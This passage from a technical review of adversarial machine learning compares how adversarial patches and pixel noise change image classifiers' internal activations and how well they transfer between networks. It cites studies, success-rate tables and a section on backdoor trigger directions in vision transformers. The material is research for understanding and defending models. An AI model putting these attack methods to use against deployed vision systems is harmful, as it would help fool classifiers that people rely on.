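| MobileNetV3 (960) | 3.8% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 35.7% | 26.5% | 17.9% |
| ResNet-18 (512) | 11.5% | 10.4% | 1.1% | 58.3% | 52.8% | 32.1% |
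| ResNet-50 (2,048) | 2.7% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 23.7% | 12.1% | 7.6% |

In ResNet-18, about 6 components account for half of the variance for the patch, compared with about 59 for PGD. Across the five networks, PGD needs 5 to 22 times as many components as the patch to reach half of the variance, but only 2 to 3 times as many to reach 90%. So the patch causes a few dominant changes plus many weaker ones that are spread out much like the changes caused by noise.

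Moving along one or two of the three NMF directions was usually enough to raise the network's confidence in the target class and lower its confidence in the original one, although more slowly than moving along the whole latent perturbation. The third direction often supported the original class. Mikriukov and colleagues suspect this happens because NMF discards the negative part of the perturbation. The network became almost certain of the target class with the full latent perturbation of BIM or PGD. It did not reach that certainty with the patch's perturbation, and when they amplified that perturbation, confidence in the target sometimes fell again.

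After the last feature map, ResNet-50 only averages and multiplies by class weights, so a long enough step along any direction that favours the target over all other classes will make the network predict the target. This makes it less surprising that one direction can reproduce an attack. The result shows that the extracted directions carry evidence for the target, but many other directions would pass the same test.

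Some directions recurred across attacks. For zebra pictures that ResNet-18 was made to classify as "banana", for example, one group of similar directions contained one from each of the four attacks. The patch's directions were the most distinct overall. For noise, the directions depended mainly on the target class. Among the directions that turned other classes into "taxi" in ResNet-50, two groups of about 20 each included directions found for pictures of vehicles, animals and fruit. That test did not include the patch, whose only target was "banana".

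### Why the small area may not be the cause

Mikriukov and colleagues applied the same patch to every image but computed new noise for each one. They list universal attacks among the cases that still need testing, although their patch is a universal attack.

As a simplified example, suppose a patch changes 9 of 49 positions by a vector of length 4, and the other 40 positions change by length 1 in random directions. If the 9 long vectors point the same way in every picture, a single component out of 512 holds about 75% of the variance. If each picture has its own patch with its own random direction, the variance over many pictures spreads evenly, and it takes 256 components to capture half of it. In this example, confining the large changes to a small area reduces the number of directions only if the pictures also share the patch's direction.

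Using the same noise on every picture could also be enough to reduce the number of components. If a fixed noise pattern caused the same change in every picture, with a different direction at each position, all the changes would fit into 49 components, and about 25 of them (5% of 512) would account for half of the variance. Real attacks will fall between these extremes, because image-specific attacks on the same target also share some directions.

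PCA adds to the effect by pooling positions, because variance depends on squared length. A change 3.4 times as long as another counts almost 12 times as much, so the few very long vectors a patch produces nearby can dominate the analysis even if the changes elsewhere are as varied as those noise produces.

Success rates also differ between networks. Pintor and colleagues' ten patches produced the target class in an average of 61.0% of pictures for SqueezeNet, 43.1% for ResNet-18 and only 1.7% for MobileNetV3. Mikriukov and colleagues do not report how often the banana patch succeeded, and it may do better or worse than average. But if it also fails on most pictures in MobileNetV3, its few dominant directions there cannot be what makes an attack succeed. They may mostly represent the presence of the patch, as they would for any object pasted into every picture. Mikriukov and colleagues' search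 for recurring patterns in the attacked pictures also suggests this, because it found the patch itself as a separate pattern.

The patch was also at a disadvantage on VGG-11, MobileNetV3 and ResNet-50, because Pintor and colleagues had computed it on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, while the noise always attacked the network it was computed on. This disadvantage cannot explain the low number of directions, since the gap is about tenfold on ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet too. It might partly explain why the patch's directions look different from those of noise.

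Finally, the results come from one patch with one target, so the small spread that Mikriukov and colleagues report (1.1% ± 0.2% in ResNet-18) doesn't show how much results would vary across patches.

### Other layer-by-layer measurements

Distances in different layers are hard to compare because unrelated clean pictures may also be closer together in some layers than in others. Steinberg and Munro (2022), in *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, therefore divided the distance between a clean picture and its attacked version by the average distance between pairs of clean pictures in the same layer. A value of 1 means the attack moved the picture as far as swapping it for another clean picture would, on average. They also counted only successful attacks, which removes one of the problems above.

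FGSM, BIM and the Carlini–Wagner attack were applied to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The normalised distance between clean and attacked activations mostly grew with depth, though it dipped at the class scores. It grew most smoothly under BIM. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed the activations least, and its distance jumped only at the end, where the network picks one label. One would expect this from noise that moves an image barely across the boundary between classes.

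In *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers*, Lemarchant, Li and colleagues (2023) used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare every pair of transformer layers, first on clean pictures and then on attacked ones. CKA measures whether pictures that are similar to one another in one layer are also similar in another, so it can compare layers with different numbers of dimensions.

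In ViT-S/16, a vision transformer with 12 blocks, noise changed these similarities most around the seventh block, in the outputs of the small networks that process each token separately. The outputs of the attention heads stayed stable except under the strongest noise, which affected them mainly in the first layer.

The changes inside the network tracked the size of the noise rather than how far it lowered accuracy. PGD limited to 0.01 of the brightness range cut the accuracy of ViT-S/16 to 6.5%, while FGSM limited to 0.062 cut it to 10.6%. Yet in the layer that reacted most, the distributions of the CKA measure for PGD and clean images had an overlap of 0.99, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.93 for FGSM and clean images. Two attacks can therefore have different effects inside a network merely because one is larger, which calls for caution when comparing faint noise with a patch whose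 pixels are unrestricted.

An attack's effect on a network's representations also depends on how the network was trained. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that clean and attacked images have very different representations in ordinary networks, while in adversarially trained networks the representations stay similar in early layers and diverge in the last.

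Steinberg and Munro tested only noise, as did Lemarchant and colleagues. Newer work also tends to cover only one kind of attack. Yun and colleagues followed noise from layer to layer, and Horiba and colleagues traced a patch in models that control robots.

### Fixed and varying triggers in transformers

Backdoor attacks, a related kind of attack, come closer to separating universality from area. The attacker adds a trigger to some training pictures and labels them with a target class, so the network learns to give that class whenever the trigger appears. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, compared several triggers in ViT-Base. Some were fixed patches, one was a fixed picture blended faintly into the whole image, and others varied from picture to picture.

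For each layer, they averaged the latent perturbation over many pictures to get one trigger direction. Removing this direction from the weights of 33 networks cut the trigger's average success rate from 97.7% to 6.7% and hardly changed accuracy on clean pictures. A single direction therefore accounted for most of the effect of both patches and full-image triggers.

They also added the direction to the activations of clean pictures. When they changed all tokens, the direction of a fixed trigger produced the target class even in the earliest layers, whether the trigger was a patch or covered the whole picture. For triggers that varied between pictures, adding the direction in early layers did not have the full effect. On this measure, the result depended on whether the trigger was fixed, not on how much of the picture it covered. This was partly inevitable, because averaging keeps only what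 the pictures have in common, and in early layers a fixed trigger causes nearly the same change in every picture.

Another test by Karayalçin and colleagues suggests that the strength of a perturbation also matters. They attacked the backdoored networks with PGD noise of 8/255 and compared the resulting change in latent activations with the trigger direction. For two faint full-image triggers, noise that led to the target class resembled the trigger already in the middle layers. For a visible patch, the noise showed some similarity only in the last layers, where any two attacks with the same target should have similar effects. They attribute this to the limit on PGD, which prevents the noise from imitating a strong patch. However, these networks had learned their triggers in training, so a patch optimised against an ordinary network may work differently.

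### Changing one property at a time

Several studies vary area or strength separately but measure success, not activations. They show what a fair comparison has to control.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, confined noise to smaller and smaller regions in the centre of 50 pictures. PGD with a limit of 0.02 per pixel value fooled Inception-V3 on every picture when it could change the whole image, on 84% when it could change half of the area, and on 36% when it could change a quarter. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no such limit, and its success fell only from 82% to 72%, while the range of its pixel changes more than doubled. Shrinking the area therefore reduces success much less when the attack can compensate with larger pixel changes. If an experiment shrinks the area under a tight limit, many attacks will fail, and the pictures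 on which they still succeed may be unusual.

Strength can also vary while the total change stays fixed. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, limited the sum of all absolute changes and then added a cap on each pixel value. They describe the spread of a perturbation by

$$S_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i|\delta_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$$

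which equals the number of changed values if all of them change equally. It would be 7,500 for a 50 by 50 patch with equal changes and 150,528 for full-strength noise on the whole picture.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, capping pixel changes at 4/255 reduced the largest change by 97% but lowered the attack's success rate only from 89.0% to 85.0%. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, attacks kept a median of 97% of their success under caps of at most 32/255. Large changes to individual pixels were therefore mostly unnecessary, at least for attacks that can spread their changes across the image. The cap has to apply during the search. Clipping a finished perturbation lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points more, because the search could not shift the change to other pixels.

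Where the change goes matters more. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) reports that, with the total change held fixed, success on ImageNet rose from 24.0% to 40.8% as the share in the most important tenth of locations grew from 10.5% to 21.2%. Ozbulak and colleagues compared three arrangements of about 17% of the pixels: a central square, a frame around the edge and a random scatter. For noise that transferred from ResNet-50 to AlexNet, the average Euclidean length was 3.5 for the square, 4.8 for the frame, 4.6 for the scatter and 6.8 for noise on the whole picture. An experiment on area therefore has to hold position fixed and test whether grouping the pixels into a block affects the result.

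### An experiment that would separate the causes

The design below uses the same targeted PGD for every attack, runs it on the network being attacked, and applies the area and strength limits after each step.

| Property | Settings |
|---|---|
| Area | Whole picture; one quarter of it (112 by 112 pixels); 50 by 50 pixels |
| Largest change per pixel value | 8/255; 32/255; no limit (squares only) |
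| Pictures that each pattern must work on | 1; 1,000 |

This gives 16 combinations. Both squares sit in the same corner, so they rarely cover the main object. Another set of attacks scatters the small square's pixels over the whole picture. For universal patterns, the attack minimises the average loss over the 1,000 pictures, as Park and colleagues did for noise, and all measurements use new pictures. No pattern has to survive movement, because that requirement would add another difference.

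ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 suit the experiment because their class scores are averages over positions, so we can see exactly where an attack adds evidence.

This is harder to interpret in transformers, where tokens exchange information across the picture. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, found that Swin Transformer recognised the object at one or more background positions in 89.2% of pictures, but in only 35.8% when the object was hidden. For ResNet-50, the figures were 34.5% and 28.7%. For a transformer with a class token, the latent perturbation of that token is a better measure.

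The remaining problems call for changes to the analysis:

- **Success.** Compare pictures on which the target class leads by a similar margin, and report the results for all pictures separately, since selecting successes can itself introduce differences.
- **Size.** Scale each picture's latent perturbation to the same length before PCA, and report the original length on its own.
- **Positions.** Run PCA once on the average change, with one vector per picture, and once on only those positions near the corner, for noise as well as patches.
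- **Number of pictures.** With one vector per picture, 50 pictures can never give more than 49 components. ResNet-50 has 2,048, so the experiment needs several thousand pictures.
- **Fixed objects.** Paste a square of random pixels and an ordinary photograph into the same corner. If they also cause changes along few directions, a low number says little about attacks.

The search must also be equally thorough in every combination, because a difference between two kinds of attack could otherwise come from a poor search for one of them. For example, Lovisotto and colleagues' attack with a 16 by 16 patch left DeiT-Base with 13.1% accuracy, while a stronger attack with a patch of the same size in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) left it with 0%.

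Each explanation predicts a different pattern in the number of components that hold half of the variance:

| Main cause of the low number | Image-specific patch | Universal noise of 8/255 on the whole picture | Raising the limit on pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | High, like PGD noise | Low, like the universal patch | Little effect |
| Small area | Low, like the universal patch | High, like PGD noise | Little effect |
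| Strong pixels | Low | High | Lowers the number at every area |
| Small area and universality together | Fairly high | In between | Little effect |
| Differences in success or size | Same as all others after matching | Same as all others after matching | No effect after matching |

Existing evidence suggests that universality plays a large role. Zhang and colleagues found that when universal noise is added to an image, VGG19's late-layer activations resemble those the noise produces on its own. Image-specific noise does not have this effect. Because universal noise produces similar activations across images, it should reduce the number of directions even when the attack covers the whole image, but these measurements do not show whether the number would fall as low as it does for a patch. An image-specific patch is the most informative case to add first, because it keeps the small area and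 strong pixels of Mikriukov and colleagues' patch and removes only its universality.

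## Why full-image noise transfers between models

Noise computed on one network often fools another that the attacker has never seen. Published success rates range from 0% to almost 99%, even for the same source network and the same limit on pixel changes. Much of that range comes from the effect researchers want the noise to have, which networks they test it on and how they count successes.

### How researchers count successes

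Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than 100 transfer attacks and tested many of them under the same conditions. They count the share of attacked pictures that the victim labels wrongly:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal A}\mathbf 1\big[f(x')\neq y\big]$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of attacked pictures, $f$ is the victim, and the bracket is 1 when the label is wrong and 0 otherwise. The count includes pictures that the victim would have mislabeled without an attack. Nearly every weak attack has a success rate of about 40% against the adversarially trained victim, but most of that is probably ordinary error.

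Other researchers exclude such errors. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) count only pictures that the victim first labelled correctly. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) keep only pictures that every network in the comparison labels correctly. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) also require the noise to fool the source model. This requirement usually raises the transfer rate, because noise that fails on its source model seldom works on others.

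Differences in how studies count errors do not explain every gap between their results. Wang, Ge and colleagues and Wang, Zheng and colleagues both tested the OPS attack, using a ResNet-50 to make the noise and a limit of 16/255. It fooled a Swin Transformer on 96.3% of pictures in the first study and 67.2% in the second. Swin misclassified only 15.7% of pictures under one weak attack in the first study, so mistakes on clean pictures can't account for the 29-point gap. The two studies probably used different versions of Swin, which can affect the success rate as much as the choice of attack.

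Wang, Ge and colleagues report an average of 27.7% for BIM, the basic iterative method, but that average includes the source model itself, at 99.6%, and five defences. The average over the seven other undefended networks is 19.6%.

### Current success rates

The table shows their untargeted results for noise of 16/255 computed on ResNet-50.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
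|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| BIM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

BIM almost always fools the source model, but it transfers worse than FGSM, which takes a single step. BIM's many small steps fit the noise to details of the source model that other networks don't share. Among the newer attacks, MEF avoids this by searching for noise that keeps the loss high even when the noise changes slightly, and OPS avoids it by combining random transformations with random perturbations of the attacked image.

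Wang, Zheng and colleagues varied the limit and the goal. Each figure below is the average over three ordinary networks with other architectures (ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B). BFA attacks the source model's internal features.

| Goal and limit | PGD | BFA | MEF | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class, 16/255 | 6.2% | 51.4% | 49.4% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong class, 4/255 | 2.8% | 6.9% | 8.6% | 14.3% |
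| Chosen class, 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Chosen class, 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

They argue that high untargeted success rates at 16/255 may come from damage to the picture rather than from a weakness that the networks share. The size of the noise can't fully explain these rates, because PGD had the same limit and reached only 6.2%. But a good transfer attack may shape its noise so that it hides the object from any network. Damage alone would rarely lead to one chosen class out of 1,000, so a targeted attack is a better test, and by that test OPS does find a weakness that the networks share.

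The targeted figures for the other attacks are probably too low. The attacks ran for only 10 steps, whereas Wang, Ge and colleagues use 300 for targeted noise. After 10 steps, MEF produced the target class on the source model in only 61.8% of cases and BFA in 27.0%, so some of the noise had already failed before it was tested on a victim model.

Noise also transfers better when the source and victim are similar. Mamede and colleagues measured this with 60 deepfake detectors, which label a face as real or manipulated. With only two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. The detectors combined six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. The study compared source–victim pairs that differed in one property at a time, using noise of 8/255. Under a version of AutoAttack, success was 22.3 percentage points higher when source and victim had the same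 design. Under a Carlini–Wagner attack averaged over small movements, success was 21.3 points higher when they shared pretraining and 19.0 points higher when they shared training data.

The average over all pairs was low, at 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for the other attack. Choosing the best source and attack for each picture raised it to 64.5%, even though no source had the victim's design or its complete training data. A real attacker would not know which source to choose, so 64.5% is an upper limit for that pool of sources, but it shows that an average over sources can be far below what the best choices achieve.

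### Shared non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to brittle patterns that networks trained on similar data share. If this is right, noise containing a class's pattern should push the victim towards that class, not just cause an error. Figures from Zhang and colleagues allow a rough check. On CIFAR-10, with noise of 8/255 computed on a ResNet-18, untargeted PGD fooled a ResNet-50 in 79.9% of cases. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would get 8.9%, but targeted PGD produced the chosen class in 39.4% of cases. On ImageNette, which also has ten classes, the even share for VGG16 would be 3.2%, and the targeted rate was 10.4%. The comparison is loose because the two attacks compute different noise, but something about the target class evidently transfers.

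PGD's 0.0% on the 1,000-class networks limits this conclusion. Any pattern of the target class that it adds on ResNet-50 is too weak to outscore the other 999 classes in a network with a different architecture. The deepfake results also suggest that a network's design, as well as its training data, affects which of the available patterns it learns.

### Aligned gradients and smooth loss surfaces

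Another explanation leaves aside what the patterns mean and looks at how the loss changes with the pixels. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the source's loss and $g_v$ that of the victim's. Noise of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ that follows the source's gradient raises the victim's loss by about

$$\Delta L_v\approx g_v\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\,g_s}{\|g_s\|}=\varepsilon\,\|g_v\|\cos(g_s,g_v)$$

With a cosine of 0.1, the noise does a tenth as much damage as noise computed on the victim. A cosine of 0.1 is still far above chance, since two random directions among 150,528 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003.

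Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, tested the idea on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. When the gradients of two classifiers were better aligned, the perturbations computed on each were more similar. They note that alignment gives only a relative measure, because transfer also depends on the size of the victim's gradients, as in the formula.

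The approximation describes one small step, but an attack takes several. On a sharply curved loss surface the gradient soon changes direction, so the attack follows bends that the victim's surface may not have. Zhang and colleagues measure this curvature by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, with smaller values meaning a smoother surface. They derive a guaranteed minimum for transfer that rises when the source is smoother and when the two models' gradients align better. The minimum depends on alignment roughly as $C-k\sqrt{1-S}$, where $S$ is the lowest cosine between the gradients for any picture and $C$ and $k$ are positive. Because $S$ comes from the worst picture, the guarantee is a poor guide to typical transfer rates, and the experiments are better evidence.

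Those experiments varied how the source model was trained and kept the victim models the same. The table shows the success rate of untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with noise of 8/255.

| Training of the ResNet-18 source | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9% | 71.4% | 93.0% |
| CutMix, strong setting | 19.5% | 15.7% | 22.6% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 97.5% | 94.1% | 99.6% |
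| SAM with a penalty on input sensitivity | 98.6% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

CutMix pastes pieces of training pictures into one another. This kind of augmentation can make a network more accurate on new pictures, but it made the network a much worse source of transferable noise. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the changed training data, which makes the network's gradients less like those of ordinarily trained victims. SAM, which looks for weights around which the loss stays low, made networks smoother and aligned their gradients better with the victims'. Directly penalising sensitivity to the input made networks even smoother than SAM did, but not always better sources, so smoothness alone isn't enough.

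*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) reports that fine-tuning a source model to agree with another network made its noise transfer better. The fine-tuning also reduced the size of the source model's input gradients, especially on images already attacked with PGD, and made the loss flatter around the resulting noise.

However, gradients at the clean picture miss part of what networks share. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared where and in which direction ordinary networks are sensitive, and found a similarity near zero. Yet OPS transfers between such networks in most cases at 16/255. These networks must therefore share weaknesses that are obscured in a single gradient by detail specific to one network, which would explain why averaging over altered copies of the picture helps so much.

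### The same function in different coordinates

In the interference account's toy networks, transfer ranged from 5% to 98%. Under this account, a network's weaknesses depend only on the angles between its features, so two networks could store their features along quite different axes and still share every weakness. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) works out what this implies for attacks on pixels and attacks on activations.

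Take a network that computes an activation vector $\phi(x)$ with $H$ entries and reads out a score $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. Build a second network by changing the coordinates with any invertible matrix $Q$, and adjust the readout to match:

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^\top w$$

Its score is $\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x)=w^\top QQ^{-1}\phi(x)=f(x)$. The two networks give the same score for every input, so adding noise to an image changes both scores by the same amount.

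Now add a vector $\delta$ to the activations instead. The first score changes by $w\cdot\delta$, but the second changes by

$$\tilde w\cdot\delta=w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

For a fixed length, the best attack on the first network points along $w$. If $Q$ is a rotation, the share of the harm that carries over is

$$R=\frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2}$$

which is the cosine between $w$ and its rotated copy. For a random rotation (or reflection), $R$ averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt H$. With 512 dimensions that is 0.044, and the chance that $R$ is even 0.2 in size is below 1 in 10,000. In half of all cases the attack pushes the second network's score the wrong way. Swapping channels has a similar effect. If one network stores fur in channel 5 and another stores it in channel 80, raising channel 5 in both does different things.

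To test this on trained networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, varying only the random initialization. They took 20 pictures of one class and computed a single perturbation to make the networks classify them all as another class. They added it either to the pixels or to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9, then ran the rest of the network as usual. They computed each perturbation on one, three, five or seven of the networks and tested it on the others.

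Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other networks as on the source networks used to compute them, or slightly worse. Activation perturbations also worked on their source networks but hardly ever on the others, even when they were computed using seven networks. Layer 1, where the networks may have diverged less, was a partial exception.

The pixel half of this experiment is weak evidence about faint noise, because Gupta and colleagues set limits of 0.25 to 1.0 on the changes. On the usual pixel scale of 0 to 1, the lowest limit is about eight times 8/255, and the highest would allow a picture of the target class to replace the original.

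A more basic limit is that real models do not compute identical functions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks differ by more than a rotation. Two networks can agree on every natural picture and still share no weakness. Suppose two pixels are always equal in natural pictures, and one network uses only the left pixel and the other only the right. The networks give the same answers on natural pictures, but an attacker who changes the left pixel fools only the first. The derivation therefore explains why activation attacks fail to transfer, but not why pixel noise transfers. Noise transfers only if the networks also respond alike to unnatural changes, which shared features or aligned gradients would have to explain.

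Activation attacks do transfer when the models' coordinates match. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one language model into 13 closely related versions and inserted optimised vectors directly before the prompt's own vectors. Attacks computed on one version often worked on the others, and average cosines between the versions' activations were above 0.9. Between independently developed models, the cosines were below 0.05 and the attacks mostly failed. But some of these pairs scored as high as 0.99 on CKA, a similarity measure that doesn't change when one model's activations are rotated. So "similar internal geometry" can mean that models share the same axes, which activation attacks need, or only the same angles, which are enough for pixel noise to transfer under the interference account.

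### Noise aimed at a middle layer

Some of the best transfer attacks target the source model's activations, which seems to contradict Gupta and colleagues. The intermediate-level attack (ILA) takes noise from another attack and refines it to enlarge the change at one chosen layer. The attack in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich and colleagues, 2019) instead moves a layer's activations towards those of a picture from the target class.

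But these attacks use the activations only as a goal, and what they hand to the victim is an altered picture. In the derivation above, the second network responds to pixel noise $\delta$ with the change

$$\tilde\phi(x+\delta)-\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\big[\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\big]$$

The victim network's early layers convert the attack into that network's activation coordinates. An attacker who copies an activation vector directly from one network to another skips this conversion.

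Aiming at a middle layer can help noise transfer because the final layers contain class boundaries specific to the source model, while the features below them are more widely shared. It doesn't always help, though. In the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues, ILA fooled VGG-16 on 68.7% of pictures, compared with 57.9% for BIM with momentum, and Swin on 32.1%, compared with 28.1%. But ILA did slightly worse than BIM with momentum on Inception-v3 (33.4%) and ViT (12.8%).

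The choice of features seems to matter more than the choice of layer. BFA suppresses features specific to the source model and strengthens those likely to transfer. It reached 94.1% on VGG-16, 82.3% on Swin and 52.7% on ViT. Its targeted rate of 0.6% in the stricter test suggests that it mostly removes evidence for the correct class. Producing a chosen class would also require strengthening the features of that class in the victim model.

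### Where the explanations disagree

The three explanations overlap, since networks that learn the same features, or arrange them at the same angles, should also have aligned gradients. They still predict different results for some changes to the source model:

| Change to the source | Shared features | Gradients and smoothness | Internal geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoother loss surface, same features and angles | No change | More transfer | No change |
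| Same features at different angles | Little change | Depends on the new gradients | Less transfer |
| Different training data, same angles between classes | Less transfer | Depends on the new gradients | Little change |

The results for SAM suggest that smoothness plays a separate role, although SAM may also change which features a network learns. The benefit of shared training data among deepfake detectors suggests that shared features matter, but nobody checked whether the detectors' internal arrangements also differed. Researchers have tested the angles directly only in toy networks. For real classifiers, the evidence is strongest for gradients and smoothness, but this explanation accounts for the least because it leaves open why separately trained networks have aligned gradients.

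### Adversarially trained source models

Adversarial training changes both a network's features and its smoothness. Zhang and colleagues found that transfer improves when the source model has had mild adversarial training and declines again when the training is strong. Training against small perturbations quickly smooths the loss surface and only slightly reduces alignment with ordinary victim models. Beyond a certain strength, the surface is already smooth, but alignment keeps falling. On ImageNette, adversarially training the source raised the success rate of 8/255 noise on MobileNetV2 from 18.3% to 59.3%.

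*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared four source architectures and eight larger victims, each with ordinary and with adversarial training. The adversarial training was mild (2/255) and the attack was strong (16/255). The attack, MIG, follows gradients averaged over darkened copies of the image. The table shows the victims' accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean more transfer.

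| Source | Adversarially trained victims | Ordinary victims |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Awad and colleagues emphasize that accuracy is lowest when noise transfers from one adversarially trained network to another. Part of the reason is that adversarially trained victims start lower, at roughly 59% to 69% on clean pictures. Comparing different sources against the same victims is safer. Replacing ordinary sources with adversarially trained ones lowers accuracy by only 6 points for ordinary victims, but by 35 points for adversarially trained victims.

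The proposed explanation is that adversarially trained networks rely on the same meaningful parts of a picture. In one example, such a network responded mainly to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one responded to feather texture and patches of background. Noise that disrupts the body should mislead almost any network, while noise that disrupts the texture should mislead only networks that use it. A few example pictures can't establish this, but the accuracies are consistent with it. The gain is much larger against adversarially trained victims, which smoothness alone doesn't obviously explain.

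Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured the shared sensitivity more systematically. For each pixel value, they recorded whether the gradient was clearly positive, clearly negative or negligible, then computed the cosine similarity between the resulting maps for different networks. The similarity was positive for pairs of adversarially trained networks, even across architectures, and near zero for pairs with at least one ordinary network. Because cosine similarity accounts for sign, the adversarially trained networks must be sensitive to the same spots and respond in the same direction when a spot is brightened or darkened.

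The transfer rates follow the same pattern. At 4/255, noise from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 0.4% of pictures, and noise from the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%, so a shared architecture helps little when the training differs. At 16/255, noise made with plain PGD on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled ordinary networks on 68% to 96% of pictures, compared with an average of 6.2% for noise from an ordinary ResNet-50. These two source networks also differ in architecture, so training may not explain the whole gap.

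Among adversarially trained classifiers, PGD at 4/255 transferred in only 5.8% of cases on average, and OPS in 5.9%. Adversarially training the source model apparently provides much of the benefit that a specialised transfer attack provides when the source is an ordinary model. Because these victims are hard to fool even directly, Wang, Zheng and colleagues also divide each transfer rate by the success rate of noise computed on the victim itself. From Swin-B to ViT-B, for example, the transfer rate is 13.6%, about a third of the 42.0% that a direct attack achieves. This adjustment may exaggerate how much the networks share, because direct attacks succeed on the easiest images, and many of these may lie so close to a class boundary that almost any perturbation would change the label.

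They extend the claim to defences that clean a picture before classifying it. Noise of 4/255 computed through one such cleaner got past eight others in 58% to 96% of cases. However, all eight passed their pictures to the same ResNet-50, so this tested transfer between cleaners but not between classifiers.

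## Why patches transfer differently

A patch that almost always works on its source model can fail almost completely on another. In tests by Labarbarie and colleagues, targeted success rates on victim models ranged from under 1% to 49%, depending on the source, the victim and the method. An explanation has to account for this variation as well as the low average.

### One source model, six groups of victims

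Labarbarie and colleagues computed each patch on a single ImageNet classifier and tested it on others, which they sorted into six groups. The older convolutional networks group has nine models, such as ResNet-18 and VGG19, trained with older recipes. The newer ResNet-50s group has two models, one trained with a modern recipe and one first trained on unlabelled images. The other four groups are EfficientNet and ConvNeXt, which are more recent convolutional designs, and DeiT and Swin, which are transformers.

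Every patch was universal and aimed at one of nine classes, such as "starfish" or "accordion". The researchers used 40,000 pictures to compute the patches and 10,000 others to test them. The patches were 70 to 90 pixels wide, and the researchers placed them at random positions toward the side of the picture to avoid covering the main object. They also applied random rotation, blur and brightness changes to imitate a physical scene.

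The table shows the targeted success rates for Brown and colleagues' method. The source and victim are different models even when they belong to the same group.

| Source of the patch | Older convolutional | Newer ResNet-50s | EfficientNet | ConvNeXt | DeiT | Swin | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older convolutional | 36.6% | 9.6% | 5.5% | 2.4% | 4.0% | 3.1% | 10.2% |
| Newer ResNet-50s | 15.6% | 9.6% | 3.7% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 6.3% |
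| EfficientNet | 37.3% | 10.1% | 29.9% | 2.2% | 8.9% | 4.3% | 15.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| DeiT | 1.4% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 11.5% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Swin | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Pasted real object | 2.9% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Patches made on the older networks worked on 36.6% of pictures when tested within that group, but on only 2.4% when tested on ConvNeXt. That is still more than a pasted picture of the real object achieved. Patches made on ConvNeXt did worse than the pasted picture on all five other groups. They worked on only 1.0% of pictures even when tested on the other ConvNeXt model, so a difference in design cannot be the only obstacle to transfer.

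Patches also transferred much better in one direction than the other. EfficientNet patches fooled the older networks on 37.3% of pictures, slightly more often than those networks' own patches did, but the older networks' patches fooled EfficientNet on only 5.5%. The older networks are easily fooled by patches from several kinds of network.

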